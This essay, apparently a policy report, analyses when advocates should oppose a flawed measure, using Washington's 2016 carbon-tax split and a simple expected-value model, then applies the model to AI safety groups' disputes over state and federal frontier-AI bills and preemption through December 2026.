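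It is also unclear whether Initiative 732 had to fail for the cap to pass. Two years after the vote, lawmakers could have amended the tax by a simple majority, and in 2021 Democrats could have added a cap or replaced the tax with one. That would have been harder because the carbon revenue would already have been paying for lower sales taxes, so any new spending on transport or clean energy would have required a higher carbon price or the return of an unpopular tax. Lawmakers might also have been reluctant to amend an initiative, as Becky Kelley had warned.

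The better law resulted more from the legislature's ability to bargain than from the 2016 defeat. Critics could reasonably have expected a better policy if they waited, but in 2016 they could not have known that they would wait until 2023, or that voters would reject the critics' own measure in the meantime.

### Money, time and trust

Supporters spent $19.6 million on the two defeated measures, including $16.4 million on the second. Only part of this was a cost of the split. If united support would have raised the first measure's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, it would have saved donors an expected $1.6 million or so, which is 10 percent of the spending on the second measure.

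Audubon Washington received more than $1.2 million from about 120 donors for the last three weeks of the campaign, and Gatton reported that most of them had never given to Audubon before, so Initiative 732 did not simply take money from established groups. Environmental groups that opposed the tax spent nothing on advertising against it, according to Inside Climate News' *Washington State Voters Reject Nation's First Carbon Tax*. Most of the waste was in duplicated work, as two coalitions each wrote policies, paid for polls and recruited volunteers. Carbon Washington collected roughly 350,000 signatures, but much of the movement would not join its campaign.

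The split caused personal damage. Some members of the Sierra Club's Washington chapter quit because it refused to support the tax. Alan Durning of Sightline wrote that even discussing the initiative was "a task we undertake with trepidation." Alicia Garza, a co-founder of Black Lives Matter, accused Bauman of "blackwashing," partly because he had suggested that the initiative matched some of that movement's platform. Four members of The Stranger's editorial board published a dissent from the paper's endorsement of the tax.

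Most of the organizations were working together again within two years. *What's Next After Carbon Pricing Initiative Fails Twice?* (Dawid 2018) described environmentalists as unified behind the fee. After the fee lost, Audubon Washington shared the cost of an exit poll with Climate Solutions, The Nature Conservancy, Washington Conservation Voters and the Washington Environmental Council, none of which had backed the tax in 2016. Audubon Washington's *November election did not temper voters' taste for climate action* (2018) reported that two-thirds of the 1,216 voters polled wanted all the state's electricity to come from clean sources by 2045, as did 71 percent of those who supported climate action but had voted against the fee. The groups were using the poll to encourage legislators, so they had reason to choose questions that would get favorable answers, but paying for it together suggests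 that they trusted one another enough to plan the next step.

The movement split again over the 2021 law, but with different sides. The Washington Environmental Council and Front and Centered, which had both refused to support the tax in 2016, disagreed about permit trading. The first fight therefore probably did not leave permanent camps.

Participants drew lessons mostly about timing. Gatton regretted that Audubon had not endorsed the initiative until July 2016, and wanted to help shape the next policy before its sponsors had finished writing it. Bauman thought Sightline's careful analysis, published that August, came "much too late" to answer opponents on the left. The Alliance's steering committee had ruled out support 14 months earlier, so he was probably right that few of its members were still open to persuasion. Neither Gatton nor Bauman blamed the defeat on the split alone. Days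 after the vote, Bauman told Audubon that his campaign could have handled both the policy and the politics better, and that Americans cared less about climate change than he would like.

### Other states

Both sides believed that Washington's vote would influence the rest of the country. In *I-732 would have tackled the root causes of climate change*, Carbon Washington's statement after the defeat, Bauman said that many states were looking at the initiative as a model and predicted a nationwide movement. Four days before the vote, the writer Naomi Klein had warned that a tax without money for climate justice would set "a disastrous precedent" and could hold the movement back for a decade.

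No state had adopted a carbon tax when Anderson and colleagues published their study in August 2019. Bauman had helped write guides for other states in 2016 and 2017, and he went on to campaign in Utah after the loss. He could point legislators to British Columbia, but the loss left him without an example of an American state that had taxed carbon and returned the money.

The split deserves only a small part of the blame for the defeat's effect on other states. If Initiative 732 would probably have lost anyway, other states would still have seen a liberal electorate reject a carbon tax. The precinct study predicted that voters in every other state would have rejected the measure too, so a narrower defeat in Washington would hardly have encouraged other states to put it on the ballot.

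## When opposing a flawed measure makes sense

Most of the groups that refused to back Initiative 732 believed Washington could get a better carbon price by waiting. Whether that belief justified opposing the tax depends on how likely the better measure was, how much better it would have been and how long it would have taken.

### The basic test

Four quantities decide the matter:

- *B* is the value of the measure on offer, compared with having no law.
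- *A* is the value of the alternative that the group prefers.
- *p* is the chance that the alternative passes later if the present measure fails.
- *d* is the discount for delay, meaning the share of *A* that remains if the alternative comes late.

If the present measure passes, the group gets *B*. If it fails, the group can expect *p* × *d* × *A*. Suppose the group's opposition lowers the measure's chance of passing by *k*. Opposition then changes the expected result by *k* × (*p* × *d* × *A* − *B*), so it helps only when *p* × *d* × *A* exceeds *B*, regardless of how influential the group is. Greater influence makes the gain or loss larger.

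For example, let *A* be 130 and *d* be 0.85. That discount fits a law that would do equal good in each of the next 20 years but starts three years late, so that only 17 years of benefit remain. The late alternative is worth 110.5 if it is certain to pass. If *B* is 100, opposition helps only if *p* is above about 90 percent. If *B* is 60, *p* needs to be above only about 54 percent. So a group can be right that its own plan is 30 percent better, have an 80 percent chance of passing it later, and still do harm by opposing the plan on the ballot.

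Some people in 2016 held views that made *p* irrelevant. Opponents wrote in Cascade PBS's *Washington can do better on climate than I-732* (2016) that the initiative would probably do more harm than good. If so, *B* is below zero, and opposing the measure helps even if nothing better ever passes. By contrast, The Washington Post's editorial board, quoted in a campaign release on Business Wire, thought the critics' approach "would be worse than what is on Washington's ballot." If *A* is below *B*, no value of *p* can justify waiting.

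### Repairs, defeats and damaged relationships

The basic test leaves out the chance that lawmakers will improve the measure after it passes. Let *r* be the chance that they turn it into the preferred alternative after the same delay. Passing the measure is then worth *B* + *r* × *d* × (*A* − *B*). If *r* is 20 percent, the required *p* rises from 90 to 95 percent when *B* is 100, and from 54 to 65 percent when *B* is 60.

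A defeat can also change *p*. In *Initiative 732* (Chrysostom, 2016), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, one commenter worried that a loss might end the chances of a carbon price for five or ten years, but also wondered whether voters who felt torn about the tax would pass the next measure to ease their consciences. A poll after the election gave some support to the second idea, as almost 30 percent of the voters interviewed thought the tax was "too flawed" and wanted to wait for a better one (Naked Capitalism, 2018). But the next measure did only 2.7 points better, so many people who say they are waiting for a better measure may not vote for it.

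Small changes in *p* can reverse the answer. When *B* is 60 and *p* is 60 percent, opposition helps because the alternative is worth about 66. If the defeat itself lowers *p* to 50 percent, the alternative is worth only 55 and opposition does harm. A heavier defeat may also make lawmakers more nervous about the alternative, which is a reason not to campaign against a measure that will lose anyway.

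Finally, a group that opposes a measure can lose allies. If *B* is 60, *p* is 70 percent and the group can lower the measure's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, its expected gain is only 1.7 points on the scale where the alternative is worth 130. A small loss of trust could outweigh that gain. A group with less influence would gain even less while angering the same people, so it may do better to stay silent than to campaign against the measure, even when it hopes the measure fails.

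### Why a group left out of the drafting might threaten to oppose

So far *B* has been fixed, but a group may be able to raise it by bargaining. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied votes in which one party, the agenda setter, writes a proposal and everyone else must accept it or keep the status quo. Voters who dislike the status quo will accept a proposal far from the one they would have written, and the setter can take advantage of this.

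Suppose a voter wants to spend $50 million on local schools and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejecting the school board's budget would leave the schools with nothing, the voter will accept any budget up to $100 million. If rejection would leave them with $30 million, the voter will accept no more than $70 million. A school board that wants to spend as much as possible therefore does best when rejection would leave the schools with little or nothing.

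Oregon had a system like this. School boards needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal maximum based on the district's spending in 1916, and in many districts the maximum was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low maximum would spend more than similar districts with a high one, but they had not yet tested this.

They thought the model also suited California-style initiatives, because rival proposals are so expensive to produce. In 2016 neither Washington's lawmakers nor the Alliance offered an alternative, so voters had to choose between Carbon Washington's proposal and no carbon price.

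Environmentalists disliked having no carbon price more than anyone else. In the agenda-setter model, this weakens their position because a drafter can expect their votes for almost any reasonable tax. Businesses and conservatives were more comfortable with the status quo, so a drafter who wanted their support had to offer them something, such as tax cuts. Carbon Washington also had better reasons for its design, including fairer taxes, but it still had an incentive to spend the carbon revenue on winning over skeptics rather than on people who already wanted a carbon price.

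A credible threat to oppose can change that incentive. The threat is most credible when the group has another plan that might pass, because rejecting a poor offer then leaves it with *p* × *d* × *A* instead of nothing. If *p* is 50 percent, this fallback is worth about 55, so the group has good reason to reject an offer worth 40, and the drafter should know that.

An offer of 80 is different, because defeating it would leave the group worse off. The group might still oppose it to make future drafters take its threats seriously. If its opposition lowers the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, the group loses an expected 2.5 points, which may be worth it for better treatment in later negotiations. Romer and Rosenthal left out such calculations because they modeled a single vote with no coalitions.

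Threatening to oppose a measure can improve it only while someone can still change the text. By the time justice groups came out against Initiative 732 in June 2015, Carbon Washington could no longer amend it without starting again. The groups could defeat the measure or persuade its sponsors to abandon it, but not improve it. They might still have had a good reason to object, since their objections could influence whoever drafted the next measure.

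Some threats took the form of predictions. The Alliance had always told Carbon Washington that a revenue-neutral tax would lose the left and its big donors without gaining any Republicans, according to a summary by Roberts quoted by the Institute for Energy Research, which opposes carbon taxes. The warning about Republicans was a forecast, but the Alliance's members could make the warning about the left come true themselves. One Democratic legislator was more direct, saying his side "would oppose I-732 if it was even one dollar revenue-negative," according to a message from Carbon Washington quoted by Seattle Transit Blog (2015).

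### Carbon Washington's choice in December 2015

Carbon Washington could also threaten to file its signatures. Mazza argued in Daily Kos that this threat had won real concessions from the established groups. They offered equal control of the campaign and a simple fee instead of cap-and-trade, which he thought was too complicated to explain to voters. They also offered to deposit money for a new petition drive, which made their promise more credible because breaking it would cost them money.

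Both measures were meant for the November 2016 ballot, so delay mattered little in this decision. Carbon Washington had to weigh its own initiative's chance of passing against the joint measure's chance of reaching the ballot and passing.

| December 2015 poll | Initiative 732 | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 44% Yes, 40% No | 57% Yes, 36% No |
| After a simple explanation | About 60% Yes | 65% Yes or more |
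| After arguments from both sides | 48% Yes, 47% No | About 53% Yes, 45% No |

Seattle Transit Blog reprinted these figures from Carbon Washington's message. The alternative's final result also included 8 percent undecided. Its numbers add up to 106 percent, so at least one of them is wrong.

The comparison probably favored the alternative. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Politics is the strong and slow boring of hard boards* pointed out that the pollsters had compared a real initiative with a theoretical one, whose faults are easier to hide. The alternative did not yet have exemptions or spending rules that opponents could attack.

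Suppose Carbon Washington valued the two measures equally, and gave its own a 30 percent chance of passing and the joint measure a 45 percent chance if it reached the ballot. Standing aside would make sense only if it was at least two-thirds sure that its new partners would get the joint measure onto the ballot. The percentages are illustrative, but they show how reasonable people could disagree. Bauman gave more weight to the polls, and many volunteers to their doubts about the Alliance.

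### The critics' choice in 2016

By the fall of 2016, the critics had to decide what to do about a measure that might pass. A poll that Storrow reported in October found 42 percent in favor, 37 percent against and 21 percent undecided.

Supporters of the tax saw little reason to wait. Alex Lenferna, a campaign fellow, told ThinkProgress that Washington was unlikely to see another carbon-pricing policy for the foreseeable future. The Alliance still had no final text, and ThinkProgress expected the Alliance's approach to provoke the oil industry and face a low-turnout electorate in 2018. Lawyers, Guns & Money warned that 2018 could also bring a backlash against Hillary Clinton, whom many expected to be president by then. Anyone who valued the tax at 100 needed to be 90 percent sure of the alternative, and nothing known at the time justified that confidence.

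Critics valued the tax less, so they could accept a lower *p*. Someone who valued it at 60 and trusted the alternative's 53 to 45 lead might have estimated *p* at 60 percent. That would justify opposing the tax if lawmakers were never going to improve it, but not if there was even a 20 percent chance that they would.

A *p* of 40 percent seems more realistic for a measure that nobody had written. At that level, opposition made sense only for people who valued the tax at less than 44, about a third of what they thought the alternative was worth. The Labor Council could have believed this, since it expected the tax to damage public services and do little for the climate. Opposition is harder to justify for a group that considered the tax a useful but incomplete step, unless the group wanted to influence future drafters. Withholding support was easier to defend for groups unsure whether the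 tax was better than waiting.

Both sides also appealed to urgency. In The Nation's *The Carbon Tax on the Ballot in Washington State*, Naomi Klein argued that climate action had been delayed so long that there was "just one shot to get the policy right." Gatton, by contrast, wrote that even imperfect action now matters more than action a decade later. Urgency also makes waiting more harmful. If *d* falls from 0.85 to 0.7, a critic who values the tax at 60 has to be 66 percent sure of the alternative, up from 54 percent. Klein's argument works only if the tax would have achieved very little or prevented something much better.

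### Disputes about values and disputes about probabilities

People who agreed on every probability could still have disagreed about whether to support the tax because they valued it differently, and more polling could not have settled that disagreement. If *p* was 60 percent, someone who valued the tax at 60 should have opposed it, while someone who valued it at 80 should have supported it.

| Dispute | Part of the model | What kind of dispute it was |
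|---|---|---|
| Whether a fairer tax system makes up for leaving people out of the drafting | *A* and *B* | Values |
| Whether households or public institutions should control the money | *A* and *B* | Mostly values |
| Whether public spending would cut emissions faster than the price alone | *A* and *B* | Fact |
| Whether the swap would lose revenue | *B* | Probability |
| Whether voters would soon pass something better | *p* | Probability |
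| Whether lawmakers would repair the tax | *r* | Probability |
| How much a few years of delay would matter | *d* | Both |

Sightline traced part of the argument over revenue to political philosophy. Conservatives and many economists put individuals and businesses first, while much of the left puts more trust in public institutions. But campaigners also disagreed about which use of the money was more likely to win votes. Sightline cited research in which people switched from favoring environmental spending to favoring rebates once they learned how much the carbon price would cut pollution and what it would cost poorer households. The alternative's lead in the polls may therefore have depended partly on what pollsters told people.

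In practice, the two kinds of dispute were hard to separate. The tax's harshest critics tended to be the most hopeful about replacing it, and its strongest supporters tended to see no other chance. But a critic could have considered the tax badly unfair and still doubted that anything better would pass by 2020.

### Whether weak laws block stronger ones

Klein wrote that "something" can be worse than nothing if it stands in the way of better proposals. A critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington's carbon tax* claimed that if the state adopted a carbon tax without mandatory cuts, "you never get to mandated reductions."

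Even if this is true, it does not justify opposition by itself, because the weak law can block a better one only if the better one would otherwise have passed. The basic test already assumes that passing the weak law rules out the better one for good, and a group that values the weak law at 60 still needs a 54 percent chance of passing the better one before opposition makes sense.

Theory gives some reason to expect a modest carbon tax to block a better one. Romer and Rosenthal imagine a town deciding whether to replace an old bridge. The better the old bridge, the less voters will agree to spend on a new one, and if the old one is good enough, they will approve nothing. Voters who already have a modest carbon tax may likewise see less need for a better one.

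The comparison applies only when the new policy has to replace the old one. Many climate policies can be added to a carbon price. Sightline noted that British Columbia and California had both combined theirs with strict building codes and appliance standards, which is evidence against the claim that a tax rules out mandates.

A flawed measure could more plausibly block a better one when the dispute is over money, because the state cannot spend the same revenue twice. Even so, British Columbia's original design only delayed a change in how the revenue was used, since a new government later spent the money from further tax increases on its own priorities.

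Becky Kelley's warning that Washington rarely goes further than its initiatives has at least one important exception. In 2006 voters passed Initiative 937, which required large utilities to get 15 percent of their power from renewable sources by 2020. In 2019 lawmakers went much further and required all the state's electricity to be clean by 2045. But that took 13 years, so people who accept a weak law may wait a long time for a stronger one.

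### Whether a first law builds support for the next

Supporters of Initiative 732 hoped it would lead to more climate laws. Audubon Washington's *Open Letter Supporting Initiative 732 by Leading University of Washington Climate Scientists* argued that successful regional efforts spur national action. Canada offered some encouragement, as Prime Minister Justin Trudeau proposed a national carbon price in October 2016, eight years after British Columbia introduced its tax. But this sequence does not show that British Columbia's example caused the national policy, and Quebec was also pricing carbon by then.

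Other early laws did not last. Australia abolished its carbon price in 2014, two years after introducing it, and British Columbia ended its tax for consumers in 2025.

Washington's 2021 law is better evidence that a carbon price can gain defenders, since voters refused to repeal it and lawmakers later tightened parts of it. But it was a strong law that paid for visible projects. Initiative 732 would have given most people a slightly lower sales tax, which they might not have noticed or connected with the carbon tax. Its most likely defenders would have been the low-income workers who received the tax credit.

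These cases are too few to estimate *r* reliably, but they suggest it is above zero. This matters most to people who think a measure is weak, because they have the most to gain from improving it. If lawmakers had an even chance of turning a law worth 60 into one worth 130, its critics would need to be 81 percent sure of passing the better law from scratch before opposing the weaker one.

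## Where AI safety groups divide over legislation

AI safety groups also have to decide whether to accept a flawed bill or wait for a better one. Most of their disputes are about the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, and the few companies that build them. The groups disagree about how strict the rules should be, whether federal rules are worth the loss of state ones, and whether to let anyone build AI far more capable than people. They also share legislators' attention with groups that work on harms AI already causes. Unlike Carbon Washington's critics in 2016, they have mostly argued over bills whose sponsors could still change the text.

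### Strict duties or transparency

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, a strict bill that would have covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode), and Economic Security California Action.

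OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Pressure for a veto came mainly from companies, investors and some Democratic members of Congress, not from safety groups that wanted a different bill.

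Two of the three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, then settled for a weaker bill, Senate Bill 53, which they sponsored with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed this bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to Center Forward (2026), the law requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. It omits the earlier bill's general duty of care, shutdown requirement and outside audits.

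New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes what was lost through the concessions. He points out that a company can comply with California's law by publishing documents that meet the formal requirements but reveal little. His example is xAI, whose safety framework describes its practices only briefly and in general terms, although its founder Elon Musk often warns about superintelligence. The state has no realistic way to demand more. Bullock still thinks California was right to start with a light law.

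One reason to agree with him is that a stricter law soon followed in Illinois, where lawmakers passed a frontier bill in May 2026 with transparency rules much like California's and a requirement for outside audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois with California and New York as the states that have enacted such laws. This is only limited evidence against the fear that a weak law blocks a stronger one, because Illinois was not replacing a weak law of its own.

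The Illinois audits may also be weak. AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The law does not explicitly give any state agency the power to write detailed rules that would prevent this.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills through June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A group that held out for a strict state law in 2025 would therefore have had to be optimistic about its chances. But groups that compromised may have won laws that change little, since those laws mirror what companies already do.

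Compromise also left part of the industry opposed. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Leading the Future, an industry-funded political committee, planned to spend many millions of dollars against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI has been friendlier to the state laws. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it welcomes them as steps towards the common national standard it would prefer.

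Safety advocates have disagreed over whether the law should impose strict duties or require transparency, but their disagreement does not seem to have decided the outcome of any of these bills. No major safety group is known to have campaigned to defeat Senate Bill 53 for being too weak. The groups lowered their demands because a governor had vetoed a stricter bill, and that bill's sponsors went on to sponsor the more modest one.

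### Federal rules in exchange for state ones

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has caused a more serious disagreement. At first Congress offered almost nothing in return. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Bullock writes that the moratorium would have replaced state laws aimed at AI with "essentially nothing."

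By November, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to block state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, then dropped the attempt. The White House kept asking for preemption. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wanted Congress to let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers, but bar them from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon."

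Safety groups had little reason to split over any of this, because it would have given no strong federal rules to the groups that wanted them and would have removed the state rules that others relied on.

#### The June draft

The choice became harder on June 4, 2026, when two members of the House released a draft with substantial federal rules in it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had favored more oversight of AI and accepted preemption after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Bullock describe the main terms of their 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act:

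- Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would publish frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage.
- Licensed outside auditors would regularly judge whether a company's precautions were adequate.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, would license the auditors and write detailed rules, with $100 million a year.
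- A company could owe up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements.
- For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

It was unclear how many state laws the last of these terms would displace. In a Q&A, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) named two California laws that the draft would wholly or partly displace. It also said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," a word the draft did not distinguish from preemption. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would not override the Illinois law.

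Bullock expected courts to read the clause broadly, looking at what a state law does as well as how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state law about chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

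| State law | What it does | Likely effect of the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Requires developers to publish summaries of their training data | Preempted, according to Trahan's office |
| California SB 942 | Requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video | Partly preempted, according to Trahan's office |
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Require safety frameworks and incident reports | "Federalized," according to Trahan's office |
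| Texas's TRAIGA | Among other things, bans building AI in order to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly preempted, according to Bullock |
| Colorado SB 189 | Replaced a stricter law on algorithmic bias | Almost certainly preempted, according to Bullock |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act | Protects children who use chatbots | Possibly preempted, according to Bullock |

Advocacy groups objected much more to the preemption than to the federal rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which works on AI safety, had started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state before the draft was released. Its president, former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake." The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said this did not justify stopping states from passing their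 own safeguards. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) also lists the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, and the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, among the opponents of preemption.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but said that passing it as written would do more harm than good. These judgments are consistent because a bill that preempts state laws has to be compared with those laws rather than with no law.

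Suppose a group's preferred law is worth 130 and the draft's federal rules are worth 60. If the state laws that the draft would block are worth 70, including those that states would otherwise pass over the next three years, the draft is worth −10, and defeating it helps even if Congress never passes anything better. If a narrower clause blocked state laws worth only 15, the bill would be worth 45. A critic who expected to wait three years for the preferred law would then need to be more than 41 percent sure of getting it to justify opposing the bill. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why groups that liked the federal rules fought so hard over one clause.

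The argument depends on what states would have done. Bullock thought the laws states would pass from 2027 to 2029 mattered more than the existing ones, because growing risks would make stricter laws politically possible. The strictest state bills have failed so far, which is a reason to doubt this. He also feared that the draft might "indefinitely" lock in a framework inadequate for later models. That word seems too strong, because the clause would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

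Bullock argued for fixing the draft instead of rejecting it, citing events that June. Eight days after the draft appeared, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argued that without a law, the executive branch would keep handling dangerous models case by case, with doubtful legal authority and no due process for the companies. He also thought federal agencies needed years to build the expertise that serious regulation would require.

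#### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, seven weeks after the draft, the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which took up the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said he had backed the first draft so that they could develop a better bill, and credited researchers and advocates with improving it.

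The biggest change was to preemption. According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the new clause covered only the catastrophic risks that the federal rules addressed. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because its preemption was too broad, now backed the bill.

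Other responses appear in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, and in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

| Group or researcher | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public Knowledge | Opposed | Supports |
| Charlie Bullock, Institute for Law & AI | Harmful as written, but worth fixing | "By far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," with some flaws |
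| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | Its policy director had concerns | Strongest federal proposal so far, but needs changes |
| Encode | Saw it as worse than the later bill | "Very much a step in the right direction," with important issues left |
| Secure AI Now | No position quoted | Strongest federal frontier bill so far, though not perfect |
| ARI | Opposed preemption and ran advertisements | Some concerns met, but "critical changes" needed |

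Trahan's office chose most of these quotations to promote the bill, so they probably make the groups look more united than they were. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the new bill meaningfully better than the draft and promised to keep working with its sponsors, but did not ask Congress to pass it. Still, no safety group in the table rejected the bill outright, and several had become more supportive in under two months.

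The sharpest remaining objection was about timing. ARI, which mostly criticized the bill, pointed out that preemption would take effect at once, while the market of private auditors would take years to develop. In the meantime, companies would be free of the state laws without being subject to federal audits. AVERI praised the bill but wanted much the same amendment as ARI, with state laws staying in force until their federal replacements were ready.

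ARI also objected that the clause had no expiry date. The June draft would have blocked many kinds of state law for three years, and the July bill would block a narrower set permanently. The change suits groups that care about state laws on children or privacy. It is less obviously good for groups that hope states will pass stronger laws on catastrophic risk, because Congress would permanently block those laws. ARI worried that loose drafting could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

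Groups also disagreed about who should check the companies. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, wanted a competitive market of private verifiers whom the government could hold to account. ARI argued in its principles for a federal law that the government should check companies itself at first, because no such market exists, and gradually hand the work over to approved private firms. Bullock thought federal rules would fix the weakness he had found in Illinois, since regulators could set standards for auditors and revoke the licenses of bad ones.

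The other disputed provisions covered decisions to release models and protections for whistleblowers. ARI objected that developers would make the first decision on whether to release a dangerous model, by weighing the costs against the benefits, although the government could halt a release. It also found no channel for employees to report violations. The June draft had protected only whistleblowers who reported a breach of federal law. Bullock thought this added little, because state whistleblower laws, including California's, already cover such reports. He wanted the law to also protect employees who warn the government of serious dangers when their company has broken no law.

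#### The Senate talks and the position in December 2026

A Senate draft would go further than the House bill in some ways. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on negotiations among Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

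The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 centered on a duty of care. Groups that gave up that provision in the states could now get it from Congress, but only in a bill that also preempts state laws. No text was public when Reuters reported the terms, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many state laws the draft would displace.

The senators disagreed, and Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made her concerns public in September, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of that month. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. Cantwell had her own framework by October. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026),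 a review of her framework for the libertarian Cato Institute, insisted that any federal law should preempt state laws to avoid a costly patchwork.

The House bill had not moved far either. It went to two committees on the day it was introduced and had seen no further action by early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

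Congress had passed neither the House bill nor a Senate one by early December 2026, and the state laws remained in place. The argument over preemption had partly moved to the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025.

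The split over preemption changed what the House bill contained, but there is little sign that it decided whether the bill would pass. Party leaders had their own reasons to hold back. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, supported preemption but wanted the bill to come from the Energy and Commerce Committee rather than from Obernolte. House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the June draft the day it appeared, saying it did not meet "the enormity of the moment," and planned to finish its own framework by the end of the year.

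Advocacy groups may have contributed to that rejection. The commission said many of the organizations it had worked with shared its view, and one of its leaders, Ted Lieu, argued that a bill needs such groups' support. Trahan was also under pressure at home. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that Massachusetts progressives were campaigning against the draft. But the Democrats' objections went beyond preemption, and the bill remained stalled after its sponsors had answered much of the groups' criticism.

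### Prohibition or supervised development

Supporters of audits and incident reports assume that companies will keep building more capable AI, while others want the law to stop companies from doing so. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that show listed "precursor" traits.

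Sanders had proposed a different kind of control three months earlier. Roll Call reported in June that he wanted the federal government to take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies, with enough board votes to block harmful decisions. The public would also have shared in the profits, which depend on the companies continuing to operate. President Trump said he was interested in public stakes too. The ban addresses the risk that nobody can control what a company builds, in which case owning half of it would offer no protection.

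In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI development through mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The rules would govern his own company, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain.

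Safety groups had taken sides on the underlying question before either proposal appeared. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. ARI's principles for a federal law are closer to supervised development, because they concern how the government should test models and audit laboratories. Its criticism of the FRONTIER Act shows that ARI would leave less to the companies than some supporters of that approach would.

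In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is a reason to doubt that one company's restraint achieves much, but not a reason to oppose the law Amodei proposed, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

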